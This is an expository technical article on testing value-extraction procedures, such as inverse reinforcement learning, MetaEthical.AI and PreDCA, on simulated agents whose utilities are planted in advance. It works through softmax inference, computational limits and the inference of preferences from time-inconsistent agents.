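# Testing value-extraction specifications on simulated agents with known values

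## What does it mean to test a value-extraction specification on a simulated agent?

A value-extraction specification is a formal procedure that takes a description of an agent and returns the agent's values as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes or actions. The description may be a record of the agent's choices, or a causal model of its brain (a model of which physical states bring about which others). Some specifications aim to recover the utilities an agent acts on now, and others the ones it would reach after reflection. Interest in these specifications comes largely from artificial intelligence. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) look for ways to infer the right objective for a machine from what people do, because it is hard to write down by hand.

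The most ambitious specifications, such as June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, exist as code that no computer could run at full scale. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines how MetaEthical.AI derives a single ethical goal function from causal models of a world and the brains in it. Nobody appears to have published a run of such a specification in complete form, even on a toy agent. Researchers have published many tests of simpler, related methods, mostly from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a utility function from observed behaviour.

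Researchers test on simulated agents because nobody knows a person's utility function. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) considers recruiting subjects and collecting pairs of behaviour and values instead. The experimenters would first have to infer the values from what the subjects do or report, which requires an assumption about how biases distort both. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred values are wrong too, and a procedure built on the same assumption could match them perfectly. Experimenters also cannot assign a volunteer one bias at a time.

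Accurate predictions of an agent's behavior can't replace known values against which to check the extracted ones. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still fail to identify what they value.

A simulated agent is a program whose utility function, beliefs and decision procedure the experimenter chose. This avoids the problem because the correct answer is that utility function, which is set before the test begins.

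### States, policies and planners

Chess is a convenient example because its utility function is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets it at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The state is the position on the board, and an action is a legal move. A policy is a rule that gives the player's move, or the probability of each move, in every position. The planner *d*, which includes any biases and blind spots, turns the utility function *U* into the policy π = *d*(*U*). A beginner and a grandmaster may have the same utility function, wanting only to win, but play differently because their planners differ.

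Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, inferring the utilities (which papers in that field call rewards) from the policy or a sample of moves. The planner matters because an observer who assumes the beginner always plays the best available move will treat a blundered queen as evidence that the beginner wanted to lose it.

Few researchers assume perfect play. The standard compromise is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

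P(*a*) = exp(α*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(α*U*(*b*)), with the sum running over all available actions *b*.

When one choice leads to others, *U*(*a*) has to include expected future utility. The number α is called the noise parameter, although a higher α means less noise. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always taking the best option. Some authors divide by a "temperature" instead of multiplying by α, so an α of 2 is a temperature of one half.

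The formula can be interpreted in two ways. In econometrics, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always takes the option it likes best, and its choices look random only because the analyst can't see everything that influences them. In much of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent itself chooses randomly, and many researchers treat that randomness as error. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, but an odd choice is what the agent wanted at that moment under the first and a mistake under the second.

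### The test loop

The test is a loop that an experimenter can repeat as often as computing time allows:

1. Choose a utility function and a planner.
2. Run the agent and record its behaviour, or its internal states if the specification reads brains.
3. Hand the record to the procedure and withhold the utility function.
4. Compare the output with the planted utility.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) ran the whole loop in a psychology study, *Inferring Hidden Motives*. They tested a model of how people learn one another's social motives on simulated agents before fitting it to humans. Each simulated chooser picked between two ways of paying itself and a partner. It gave its own payoff a weight of 1 and the partner's payoff a planted weight between −1 (spite) and 1 (full altruism), and it chose by softmax. An observing program watched 24 choices and revised its estimate of the altruism weight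 after each. Over 945 pairings of chooser and observer, the correlation between estimate and planted weight reached 0.886 by the last round. The correlation was lower for noisier choosers, falling from between 0.93 and 0.95 for the steadiest third to between 0.80 and 0.84 for the most erratic.

### Two options and ten choices

As a smaller example, suppose an agent uses softmax with α = 2 to choose repeatedly between option A, with utility 1, and option B, with utility 0. It picks A with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 7.39/8.39, or 88%. Over ten choices, the most likely tally is nine A's and one B.

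The observer sees only that record. Under softmax, the logarithm of the odds of A over B equals α times the difference in utility. Odds of nine to one have a logarithm of 2.20, so an observer who knows that α is 2 infers a difference of 1.10, close to the planted difference of 1. The observer can infer only the difference, because an agent with utilities of 101 and 100 would have behaved identically. Rawat and Rust derive the same limit for the long-run values of actions in sequential problems.

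The closeness is partly luck. In 28 of every 100 such runs the agent picks A all ten times, and the best-fitting difference is then infinite. In another 23 it picks A eight times, and the estimate drops to 0.69. A careful observer therefore assigns probabilities to several candidate differences and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose the candidates are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, all equally likely at the start. After the ten choices, each candidate's probability is proportional to the chance of seeing that record of nine A's and one B if the candidate were correct. That chance is 0.88⁹ × 0.12, or about 0.038, for a difference of 1. It is only about 0.015 for a difference of 2, because an agent with such a strong preference would seldom pick B even once.

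So far we have assumed that the observer has the correct value of α. The table shows what three observers infer from the same ten choices when only one of them is correct about the noise.

| α the observer assumes | Best single estimate | Probability of 0 | Probability of 0.5 | Probability of 1 (planted) | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too noisy) | 2.20 | 2% | 9% | 27% | 63% |
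| 2 (correct) | 1.10 | 1% | 23% | 54% | 22% |
| 4 (too steady) | 0.55 | 2% | 70% | 28% | 1% |

An observer who thinks the agent is noisier than it is will attribute nine A's out of ten to a strong preference and overestimate the difference. One who thinks it is steadier will take the single B as a sign that the agent hardly cares. The data can't reveal either mistake, because behaviour depends only on α multiplied by the difference, and all three best estimates predict A nine times in ten, as observed. More data would not help. After a million choices, the first observer would be nearly certain that the difference was 2. The mistake is easy to make in practice. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work typically fixed α at a constant, whatever the kind or quality of the human feedback.

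How large the error appears depends on the score. Chan and colleagues use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer finally assigns to the planted answer, so lower is better. The correct observer in the table scores 0.61. The two mistaken ones score 1.33 and 1.27, only slightly better than the 1.39 they would have scored by ignoring the choices and keeping the four candidates equally likely. Stanley and colleagues report correlation, which can miss this sort of error entirely because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation with the truth unchanged.

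Another score is regret, the utility lost by acting on the inferred values instead of the true ones. All three observers rank A above B, so an assistant that only had to choose between the two would choose correctly with any of their estimates. Now suppose the assistant can replace B with A, but only by giving up something else worth 1.5 units of utility to the agent. The true gain from the replacement is 1, so the swap is a bad one. An assistant that estimates the gain at 1.10 declines the swap, while one that estimates it at 2.20 goes ahead and leaves the agent with a regret of 0.5. Shah and colleagues instead report how much utility is retained. They plan optimally for the inferred utilities and measure the true utility the plan earns as a percentage of the best attainable.

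### Code, approximation and definition

When a test's output differs from the planted utility, the fault may lie in the code, in the shortcuts that let the code run, or in the definition of value that the code expresses. Engineers who use computer simulations have long had separate names for the checks for the first two kinds of fault.

Code verification checks whether a program correctly implements the mathematics. It needs a problem with a known solution, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025). In the two-option case, that solution is 1.10, the value the mathematics gives for nine A's out of ten at α = 2. A program that returned exactly 1, the planted value, from this record would contain a bug. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) recommends unit tests, which check a program's building blocks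 one at a time, and reference problems, which analysts usually simplify until they can solve them. Success on such problems supports a claim about the code only under the conditions of the study.

Solution verification estimates how much numerical error remains once the code is correct. The table above contains some error because 1.10 is not among its four candidates, and a finer list would come closer. But finer lists soon require too much computation. Nine possible values for each of nine parameters give 387 million combinations, so Stanley and colleagues replaced the full grid with a much smaller weighted sample. When they compared the two on synthetic data, the correlation was above 0.993 every time.

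The shortcut can also reduce performance substantially, even when the assumption about the agents is correct. Shah and colleagues inferred the utilities of simulated agents that planned optimally in small grid worlds, using two procedures that both correctly assumed the agents were optimal. Acting on the inferred utilities earned 98.1% of the maximum reward when the procedure used an exact planner, but only 87.3% when it used a neural network trained to imitate one.

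Whether the definition is right is a separate question from whether the code is correct. In the two-option case, an agent's values were defined as the utilities that make its choices most likely under a softmax model. Suppose option A is a cigarette and the agent is the smoker who wishes to quit. Even with flawless code and an arbitrarily fine grid, the result would be a utility difference of 1.10 in favour of smoking, and debugging would not show whether that is what the smoker values.

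The nearest engineering counterpart is validation, which checks whether a model "accurately represents the real world application", as ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* puts it. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations could not establish this for their own model, because its internal soundness does not show that it describes people. They were able to compare the model's predictions with those of 83 volunteers, who predicted the choices of programmed characters in an experiment. A definition of value cannot be checked against a similar record, because there is no record of a person's true values. A planted utility provides a stipulated answer instead. How much a pass or a failure shows depends on whether it bears on the code, the approximations or the definition.

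## What has to be cut down before a full specification can run on a toy brain?

June Ku released the code for MetaEthical.AI in 2019. The design assumes what Ku called "unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world", including brains. An experimenter with an ordinary computer can supply the causal model by inventing a very small world and a very small brain. The experimenter must also find substitutes for the unlimited computation, and these affect what a test can show.

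Ku describes the stages of the procedure in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. It starts from the causal models and finds the decision algorithm that each brain runs. For each brain, it then simulates the ways the brain might revise its values, combines the results into one utility function, and translates this function from the brain's own concepts into events in the world. Finally, it merges the utility functions of all the brains using a social welfare function, a rule for combining several sets of preferences into one.

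### The world and the brain

A causal Markov model describes a system by its possible states and the rule that leads from one state to the next. Nobody has such a model of a human brain. A toy brain of three nodes, each either on or off, has eight possible states, so its model is a table with eight rows that shows which state follows each one. Ku also takes as given the ontology of the world, meaning the list of things and events it contains. The experimenter can write that list.

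Only size has to be cut at this stage. But a real application would start from an incomplete and partly mistaken model of the brain. A toy run with a perfect table can't show how the later stages would work with such a model, unless the experimenter deliberately puts mistakes into the table.

### Finding the decision algorithm

A decision algorithm, in Ku's sense, describes the brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences instead of physical states. An implementation map assigns a decision state to every brain state. Ku requires that letting the brain take a step and then mapping the result give the same decision state as mapping first and then letting the decision algorithm take a step.

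Suppose a three-node brain is a simple counter that steps through states 0 to 7 in order and then returns to 0. One map sends 0 and 4 to decision state A, 1 and 5 to B, 2 and 6 to C, and 3 and 7 to D. This map passes, because the decision algorithm can follow the fixed rule A, B, C, D and back to A. A map that sends 0 and 1 to A, and 2 and 3 to B, fails. The brain moves from 0 to 1, which is still A, but from 1 to 2, which is B, so no fixed rule covers what comes after A.

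Each of the eight brain states can map to any of four decision states, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible maps. A laptop can try them all in a moment. Only 40 pass for the counter. Four of these send every brain state to the same decision state, 12 separate only the odd numbers from the even ones, and the other 24 are the A-B-C-D map with its letters rearranged.

Ku has further criteria for choosing among the remaining candidates. The decision algorithm should be ambitious, explaining as much of the brain as possible, which counts against the four maps that explain nothing. It should compress the brain's transition rule. Its credences should be coherent, and its choices should be instrumentally rational, meaning that they serve its preferences, including its higher-order preferences, which are the agent's standards for what to value or how to decide.

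The counter is too simple for coherence and rationality to matter. It has no sensor and takes no action, so there is no reason to interpret A as "believes the room is cold and wants it warm" rather than the opposite. For every criterion to matter, a brain needs at least a sensor, a belief, a preference, a higher-order preference and an action. One on/off node for each makes five nodes and 32 states. The table shows how long an exhaustive search would take at a billion maps per second. Four decision states are enough for one yes-or-no belief and one yes-or-no preference, and adding a yes-or-no higher-order preference doubles that to eight.

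| Nodes | Brain states | Maps to 4 decision states | Time | Maps to 8 decision states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 65,536 | under 0.1 milliseconds | 16.8 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3 days |
| 5 | 32 | 4³², or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 trillion years |

So a plain search can't handle even the smallest brain with all the parts the specification looks for. A better program would do much less work by abandoning a half-built map as soon as the two routes give different results. It would save less if the brain is noisy and the program has to tolerate some differences.

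Another way to save time is to consider only maps in which each decision variable depends on at most two nodes. Five nodes form ten pairs, and each pair allows 16 rules, so three yes-or-no variables give at most 160³, or about 4.1 million, maps. However, this restriction gives the procedure a lot of information about the correct map in advance. If an experimenter stores the belief in one node and then searches only maps of this kind, success shows only that the search works on brains built to suit it.

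### Compression at toy scale

The specification measures compression by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No general method can compute this number, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually finish and print the right output. Ku says this is the only uncomputable part of the code and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest is computable in principle, though Ku concedes that the computation required may be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

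Any approximation works poorly on very small objects. Written out plainly, the counter's table takes 24 bits, three for each of its eight rows. The decision algorithm also takes 24 bits, 8 for its own four-row table and 16 for the map, so by this measure it compresses nothing. In a programming language with a built-in command for remainders, the same map takes only a few bits and the compression looks excellent. An ordinary file compressor would not resolve this either, because the gzip format, for example, adds at least 144 bits of packaging to every file, six times the length of the table.

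The choice of language matters much less for large objects. Any program in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so by the invariance theorem the two measures of complexity can differ by no more than the length of a translator. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the difference is trivial for a brain model of many billions of bits. For the counter, 1,000 bits is about 40 times the length of the whole table, so the theorem gives no useful bound. An experimenter could even design a language that gives the shortest code to their preferred decision algorithm. Simplicity also has other problems picking out true values, and using larger agents does not solve them.

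In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy discusses the same dependence and proposes a measure of agency that counts, roughly, how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to pursuing a goal. Kosoy expects the utility function inferred from a policy to be fairly stable across languages when the policy scores very high on this measure. It probably isn't stable for arbitrary policies, since there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. A policy that takes two dozen bits to describe cannot score high, so toy agents are closer to the rock than to the agents for which Kosoy expects stability.

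### What the agent's concepts refer to

After the procedure finds preferences in a brain, it has to work out what they are about. On Ku's theory, the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. A brain refers to something outside itself when its workings are easier to explain by attributing to it a thought like "the cause of this sensation" than by attributing the sensation alone.

To test whether a specification can distinguish valuing a sensation from valuing its usual cause, a toy world needs at least one case where the sensation can occur without that cause. Suppose an agent can warm its thermometer with a lighter or heat the room with a stove. It will use the lighter if it values a warm reading and the stove if it values a warm room. The brain must then be able to represent the room as the cause of the reading, which takes more nodes.

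The number of possible referents also grows quickly. If an event is any set of world states, a world of three on/off nodes has 2⁸ = 256 events, and a world of five has 2³², or 4.3 billion. An experimenter could shorten the search by giving the procedure a few candidates, such as the reading and the room. Supplying a dictionary that states what each concept refers to would be easier still, but the procedure would then return "warm room" because the experimenter had typed it in, and the test would no longer cover this stage.

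### Continuations and votes

The next stage concerns what the agent would value if it decided better by its own standards. Ku first tried to extract those standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that real brains are too messy for this. The later version simulates all possible continuations of the agent, the different ways its life could go from here, and applies a social welfare function to the utility functions the agent ends up with. It weights each continuation by its likelihood, by how well the agent's decisions about what to value satisfy its higher-order preferences, and by what Ku calls agential identity. Agential identity is high when little besides those decisions has changed the agent's values. Noise, biases and mere associations reduce it.

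A toy version can run this on a handful of continuations, but the experimenter has to choose scales for the weights and a way to combine them. For example, a smoker might have three possible futures and a simple vote between smoking and quitting. The numbers below are invented, and the vote multiplies the three weights.

| Continuation | Likelihood | Optimality | Identity | Product | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
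| Reflects and drops the taste for smoking | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 | quitting |
| Carries on as before | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.210 | smoking |
| Changes under the influence of advertising | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.003 | smoking |

Smoking wins by 0.213 to 0.162. If optimality is squared so that it counts twice, quitting wins by 0.146 to 0.064, even though the agent is the same in both votes. The experimenter would also need an independent reason to call one of these results correct, because the utility planted at the start is not the one the agent would reach on reflection.

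An experimenter can run every continuation only if the agent's life is very short. An agent with one on/off sensor has 1,024 possible input histories over ten steps and 1.1 trillion over forty. The experimenter can stop after ten steps, but this excludes any change of mind that takes longer. Sampling allows longer histories but tends to miss rare ones. If the agent reflects properly in only one continuation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing that continuation, however much weight the specification would have given it.

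The specification uses the social welfare function again at the end, to find something like a centre of gravity among the utility functions of different brains. A toy version with a single brain can skip that final step, but it still needs the function to combine continuations.

Cutting down the world can also change how the function behaves. A commenter on Ku's outline pointed out that the compromise depends on which outcomes the ontology treats as the same. Suppose two agents rank outcomes identically except that one prefers a walk to a swim and the other prefers a swim to a walk. They disagree about one pair of outcomes, but if the world distinguishes a swim in the lake from a swim in the sea, they disagree about two. Their rankings are then further apart under a rule that measures distance by counting such pairs. An experimenter shrinks a world largely by merging outcomes, so the toy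 compromise may differ from the full one even if the code is correct.

### Ku's automated tests

Ku estimated that about 42% of the program's procedures had an automated test, generally the easier functions with simpler test cases. Ku found bugs while writing the tests, but thought most were so minor that a sympathetic programmer could have worked out what the code was meant to do. Ku expected many more bugs in the untested parts, also fairly minor, though this is a guess about the harder procedures based on experience with the easier ones.

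These tests are code verification. For example, a test of the isomorphism check could present the counter with the A-B-C-D map, which should pass, and then with the map that pairs neighbouring states, which should fail. If both results are right, the procedure probably does what Ku intended. The test doesn't show whether a map that passes all the criteria identifies what the brain wants, whether the search would finish, or whether the stages work together. A reader's question, not a test, led Ku to accept that the utility functions would have to rank lotteries over outcomes, not just outcomes.

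Ku noted that code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on current machines, and suggested that "stubs" might help considerably. A stub replaces a slow procedure and returns a fixed answer. An experimenter could replace the search for a decision algorithm with a stub that returns the planted algorithm, then run the simulation of continuations on it. With enough stubs, every stage could run. But each stage would then receive perfect input from the one before, so the test would miss small errors in one stage that grow in the next.

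Ku's eventual "scaled down version" is an AI that would use heuristics to estimate real people's values from all kinds of data about them, with the full specification defining what it is estimating. A toy run instead makes the agent small and keeps more of the specification's steps.

### Indirect normativity and PreDCA

Other specifications would need different cuts. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he doubted that it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The basic idea, summarised in *Indirect decision theory*, is that the utility of a world is how good I would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

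This removes the need for an implementation map, because the simulated person gives the answer. A toy version would replace the person with a program that reflects for a fixed number of steps and then prints a utility function. But the experimenter has to write the program's method of reflection, which largely determines what it prints. If the program is written to think for 100 steps and then print *U*, a run that prints *U* is a very weak test of the specification.

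A more useful toy experiment would examine an objection that Ku raises. Christiano's approach simulates the whole person, biases included, and Ku asks whether the simulated people would grow wiser, stagnate, or gradually become different people with different values. If each step of reflection had a 0.1% chance of randomly corrupting the program's values, they would still be intact in 90% of runs after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000, and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A short run would therefore make the process look more reliable than it would be over a long one.

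In Kosoy's proposal, first called PreDCA and later Physicalist Superimitation, the AI does not start out knowing which parts of the universe are agents or which agent is its user. For each hypothesis about the universe, it has to identify all the agents, pick out the user by its causal links with the AI, and infer the user's utility function. It discards any hypothesis with no user or with several. Then it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. Kosoy describes the proposal as informal for now, so a programmer would have to settle parts of the definition before writing any code. A toy version would also need a short list of possible universes, each with a list of the programs running in it, and a finite set of policies and utility functions.

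*Finding Goals in the World Model*, by three participants in a 2022 research training programme, presents a simplified proposal inspired by PreDCA. The three say they implemented a simple example of its inference step, with very small sets of utility functions, policies and environments, but they report no results. Their agent was "Cartesian", meaning that the boundary between agent and world was fixed in advance. Kosoy also recommends starting with this case, but it leaves out the problem of finding agents inside a model of the world, which one of the three came to regard as the key difficulty in implementing the approach.

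Their formula favours utility functions that are simple and that the agent pursues competently. Competence depends on the share of random policies that would do at least as well as the agent, with a smaller share counting as more competent. In the basic version, the probability of a utility function *U* is proportional to

2^(−K(*U*)) / (share of random policies that do at least as well by *U*),

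where K(*U*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *U*.

In a small example, an agent faces four situations and turns left or right in each, so there are 16 possible policies. The agent turns right in the first three situations and left in the fourth. If it values right turns, the left turn was a mistake, and 5 of the 16 policies do at least as well as its own. If it values turning right in the first three situations and left in the fourth, it made no mistake, and only its own policy does as well. The second utility function therefore scores five times higher for competence, but it also has a complexity penalty that depends on the description language. If stating the exception takes three extra bits, the penalty is a factor of eight, and the simpler function scores higher, by 8 to 5. If a different language states it in two extra bits, the penalty is a factor of four, and the more complicated function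 scores higher, by 5 to 4, so the left turn no longer counts as a mistake.

The three authors expect that simplicity and competence will need unequal weights, and suggest finding the best balance by experimenting on simple agents whose utility functions are to be identified. Planted utilities would be useful for this. In this example, though, the best balance would depend on how many bits the chosen language needs to express an exception, and a balance tuned on simple agents might not suit people.

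### Agents and devices on a grid

A simpler procedure related to these specifications has been run, with published results. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines a procedure for calculating, from a system's behaviour, the probability that it is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device that merely reacts to its inputs. The full definition is as impractical as Ku's. It can include every computable device and every computable reward function, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For their experiments, Orseau and colleagues replaced both sets with small ones.

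An experimenter could steer a triangle one square at a time on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. Each hypothetical agent took a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the procedure averaged over possible values of ε. A device chose its move using only the kind of square in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of square and four moves make 24 combinations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible fixed rules for a device.

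That is far more than the number of implementation maps for a three-node brain, but Orseau and colleagues did not have to try the devices one by one. A device's behaviour in one combination is independent of its behaviour in the others, so a short formula can average over all the devices, including those that sometimes depart from their rule. The first time a combination occurs, the formula gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle turns left, the probability of another left turn in the same combination rises to 2/5. Implementation maps can't be split into independent parts like this, because whether one brain state has the right label depends on the label of the state that follows it.

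The table gives each side's log loss on the observed moves, in natural logarithms, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
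| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, with probability 92% |

The verdicts are sensible, and the blue balloon is the most encouraging case, because the procedure detected a goal despite a very inefficient route. But the experiment is a limited test of value extraction. Orseau and colleagues chose a few paths to illustrate particular kinds of behaviour and did not measure how often the procedure would be right over many agents with planted utilities. They also gave the procedure the layout of the grid and only four candidate goals.

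The margins are also small enough that the choice of description language could change the verdict in a fuller version. The direct trip to the magenta balloon favoured the agent hypothesis by 6.85, which is odds of about 940 to 1, or 9.9 bits. A language that needed ten more bits to state the goal would have reversed the verdict. Orseau and colleagues discuss a related problem with the unrestricted definition. Its collection of devices contains programs that can imitate any agent, so a device explanation is never penalised much more than an agent explanation, and the extra penalty is at most the length of the imitating program. A prior that also penalises computing time weakens this effect, but then almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal's description. An adjustment like that could decide the verdict for a system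 as small as the triangle.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, address a similar question using causal models, which MetaEthical.AI also takes as input. They adapt a method from inverse reinforcement learning and provide algorithms for computing the resulting measure, which can score a system against a known utility function or a class of candidates. A high score shows only that the system behaves as though it is pursuing one of those utility functions, whereas Ku's specification is also meant to establish what the agent would value on reflection.

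In another of the 2018 experiments, the triangle set off towards one balloon, turned before reaching it and went to the green one. Agents with a single fixed goal explained this path badly, scoring 92.14 against 64.49 for devices (lower is better), so the procedure would have classified the triangle as having no goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the hypothetical agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.30 and the verdict on the same moves changed from device to agent.

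## Can preferences be recovered from agents that are ignorant or time-inconsistent?

People can change course without changing their goals. Someone who sets off for one restaurant may eat at another because they found the first one closed or because they gave in to temptation on the way. Evans and colleagues built a procedure that allows for both explanations by inferring an agent's utilities, beliefs and biases together from a short record of its movements on a grid.

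### Hyperbolic discounting

The bias in their model is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome at delay *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full utility, where *k* sets how steeply the agent discounts. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, 100 dollars now is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the agent takes the 100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the smaller is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the larger 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger. But on day 30 the choice is again between 100 and 55, and the agent takes the smaller payment. An agent that discounted by a fixed percentage per day would never switch, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same.

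How such an agent plans depends on what it expects its later self to do. A Naive agent assumes that it will go on weighing its options as it does today. A Sophisticated agent knows that its preferences will shift and takes this into account. Evans and colleagues express the difference through the expected utility of an action *a* in state *s* at delay *d*:

EU(*a*; *s*, *d*) = *U*(*s*, *a*)/(1 + *kd*) + the expected value of EU(*a*′; *s*′, *d* + 1)

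Here *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action the agent expects to take there. Both types choose by softmax and set *d* to 0 for the current choice. The Naive agent predicts *a*′ using a delay of *d* + 1, as if it would still be looking ahead from today. The Sophisticated agent predicts *a*′ using a delay of 0, the delay it will actually use, so its predictions are correct.

### Two routes to lunch

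In the main example, an agent walks to lunch in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest path to the café, but it passes the farther donut store and she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, and she reaches the café by a longer path that avoids the donuts.

The numbers below are invented to show how this can happen with *k* = 1 and no noise.

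| Destination | Steps away | Utility | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 5 | 10 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Farther donut store | 6 | 10 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Café, short route | 8 | 19 | 19/9 = 2.11 |
| Café, long route | 10 | 19 | 19/11 = 1.73 |

Alice chooses the short route to the café because its value, 2.11, is the highest. After five steps, the farther donut store is one step away and worth 10/2 = 5, while the café is three steps away and worth 19/4 = 4.75. She eats donuts, though she had not planned to at any earlier point on the walk.

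Beth foresees this, so for her the short route leads to the farther donut store and is worth only 1.43. The long route to the café is her best remaining option. If that route were blocked, she would go straight to the nearer donut store. If the café were worth more than 20, she would take the short route, correctly expecting to resist the donuts.

An observer can reverse this reasoning to infer Alice's preferences from her path. She would have headed for the nearer donut store at once if the café were worth less than 15, and she would have walked past the farther one if it were worth more than 20. Her path shows that she prefers the café, but not by too much. The exact range depends on the discount rate *k*. It is about 14.3 to 16.7 if *k* is 0.5 and 15.5 to 23.3 if *k* is 2, so a single walk cannot determine both the café's value and *k*.

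An observer who assumed that Alice was consistent would have trouble explaining her path. The path is inefficient whichever food she prefers, because a donut lover would have gone to the nearer store. The observer could attribute the path to noise, or suppose that she prefers the farther branch or doesn't know that the nearer one is open.

### Inferring beliefs, biases and utilities together

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its utility function *U*, initial beliefs *p*(*s*), type *Y*, discount rate *k* and noise parameter α. The type specifies whether the agent discounts and, if so, whether it is Naive or Sophisticated. Beliefs are probabilities over states of the world, such as whether a shop is open. The agent updates them by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and it plans with them even if they are inaccurate.

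The probability of each possible agent, given the observed actions, then follows from Bayes' rule:

P(*U*, *p*(*s*), *Y*, *k*, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | *U*, *p*(*s*), *Y*, *k*, α) × P(*U*, *p*(*s*), *Y*, *k*, α)

The first factor on the right is the probability that such an agent would take the observed steps. The second is the prior, which Evans and colleagues made uniform over a bounded interval for each component. They approximated the continuous quantities with a grid of values and computed the result exactly by enumeration. They wrote each agent as a short program in WebPPL, a language that can automatically infer a program's likely inputs from its output, so a researcher can add a bias by editing the agent. The procedure still considers only the kinds of planner that researchers have written into it.

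The result is often a set of possible combinations of beliefs and preferences. Suppose a noodle shop near Beth's route is closed, and the observer doesn't know whether she knew. She may have been avoiding donuts, or have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. Her choices may also be very noisy. If she strongly believed the shop was open, a high utility for noodles best explains her path. If she didn't, her path is no evidence of how much she likes them. The procedure reports how the inferred utility for noodles depends on her belief, which is more informative than a single best guess.

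Given several episodes, the procedure can rate a preference as more likely than not even if the agent seldom acts on it. Evans and colleagues gave it three episodes in which the agent ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by Beth's detour. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency implied that the agent preferred donuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

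The reversal is striking, but the conclusion is weakly supported. If the café and the donut store had the same prior probability, as uniform priors suggest, the three episodes moved the odds from even to about 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.59. That probability also depends on the prior for noise, and it is higher when high noise has a lower prior probability.

### Human judges as the standard

Evans and colleagues evaluated their procedure by comparing its inferences with those of human judges, assuming that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations. They did not assign utilities to many agents and count how often the procedure recovered them.

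In the first experiment, 120 people saw two episodes that suggested the agent preferred the café, followed by either Alice's or Beth's path. They knew that the agent had accurate information. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and the guarantee of accurate information. Its 71 participants, 31 for a version of Alice's path and 40 for a version of Beth's, wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking one donut store better than the other, now ranked above time inconsistency. For each path, the procedure's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as the participants'. Time inconsistency scored low because even a Naive or Sophisticated agent takes these paths only if its utilities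 fall in a narrow range. In the invented example above, Beth takes the detour only if the café is worth between 18.3 and 20.

The third experiment used the three episodes with two donut meals. Of the 50 participants, 27 (54%) judged that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but for a sample of 50 that is one standard error, and the 95% margin is about 14 points. Fifty coin tosses would produce 27 or more heads about a third of the time. The experiment shows that people did not simply count meals, since about half disagreed with the count, but it does not establish that a majority of people would judge that the agent preferred the café.

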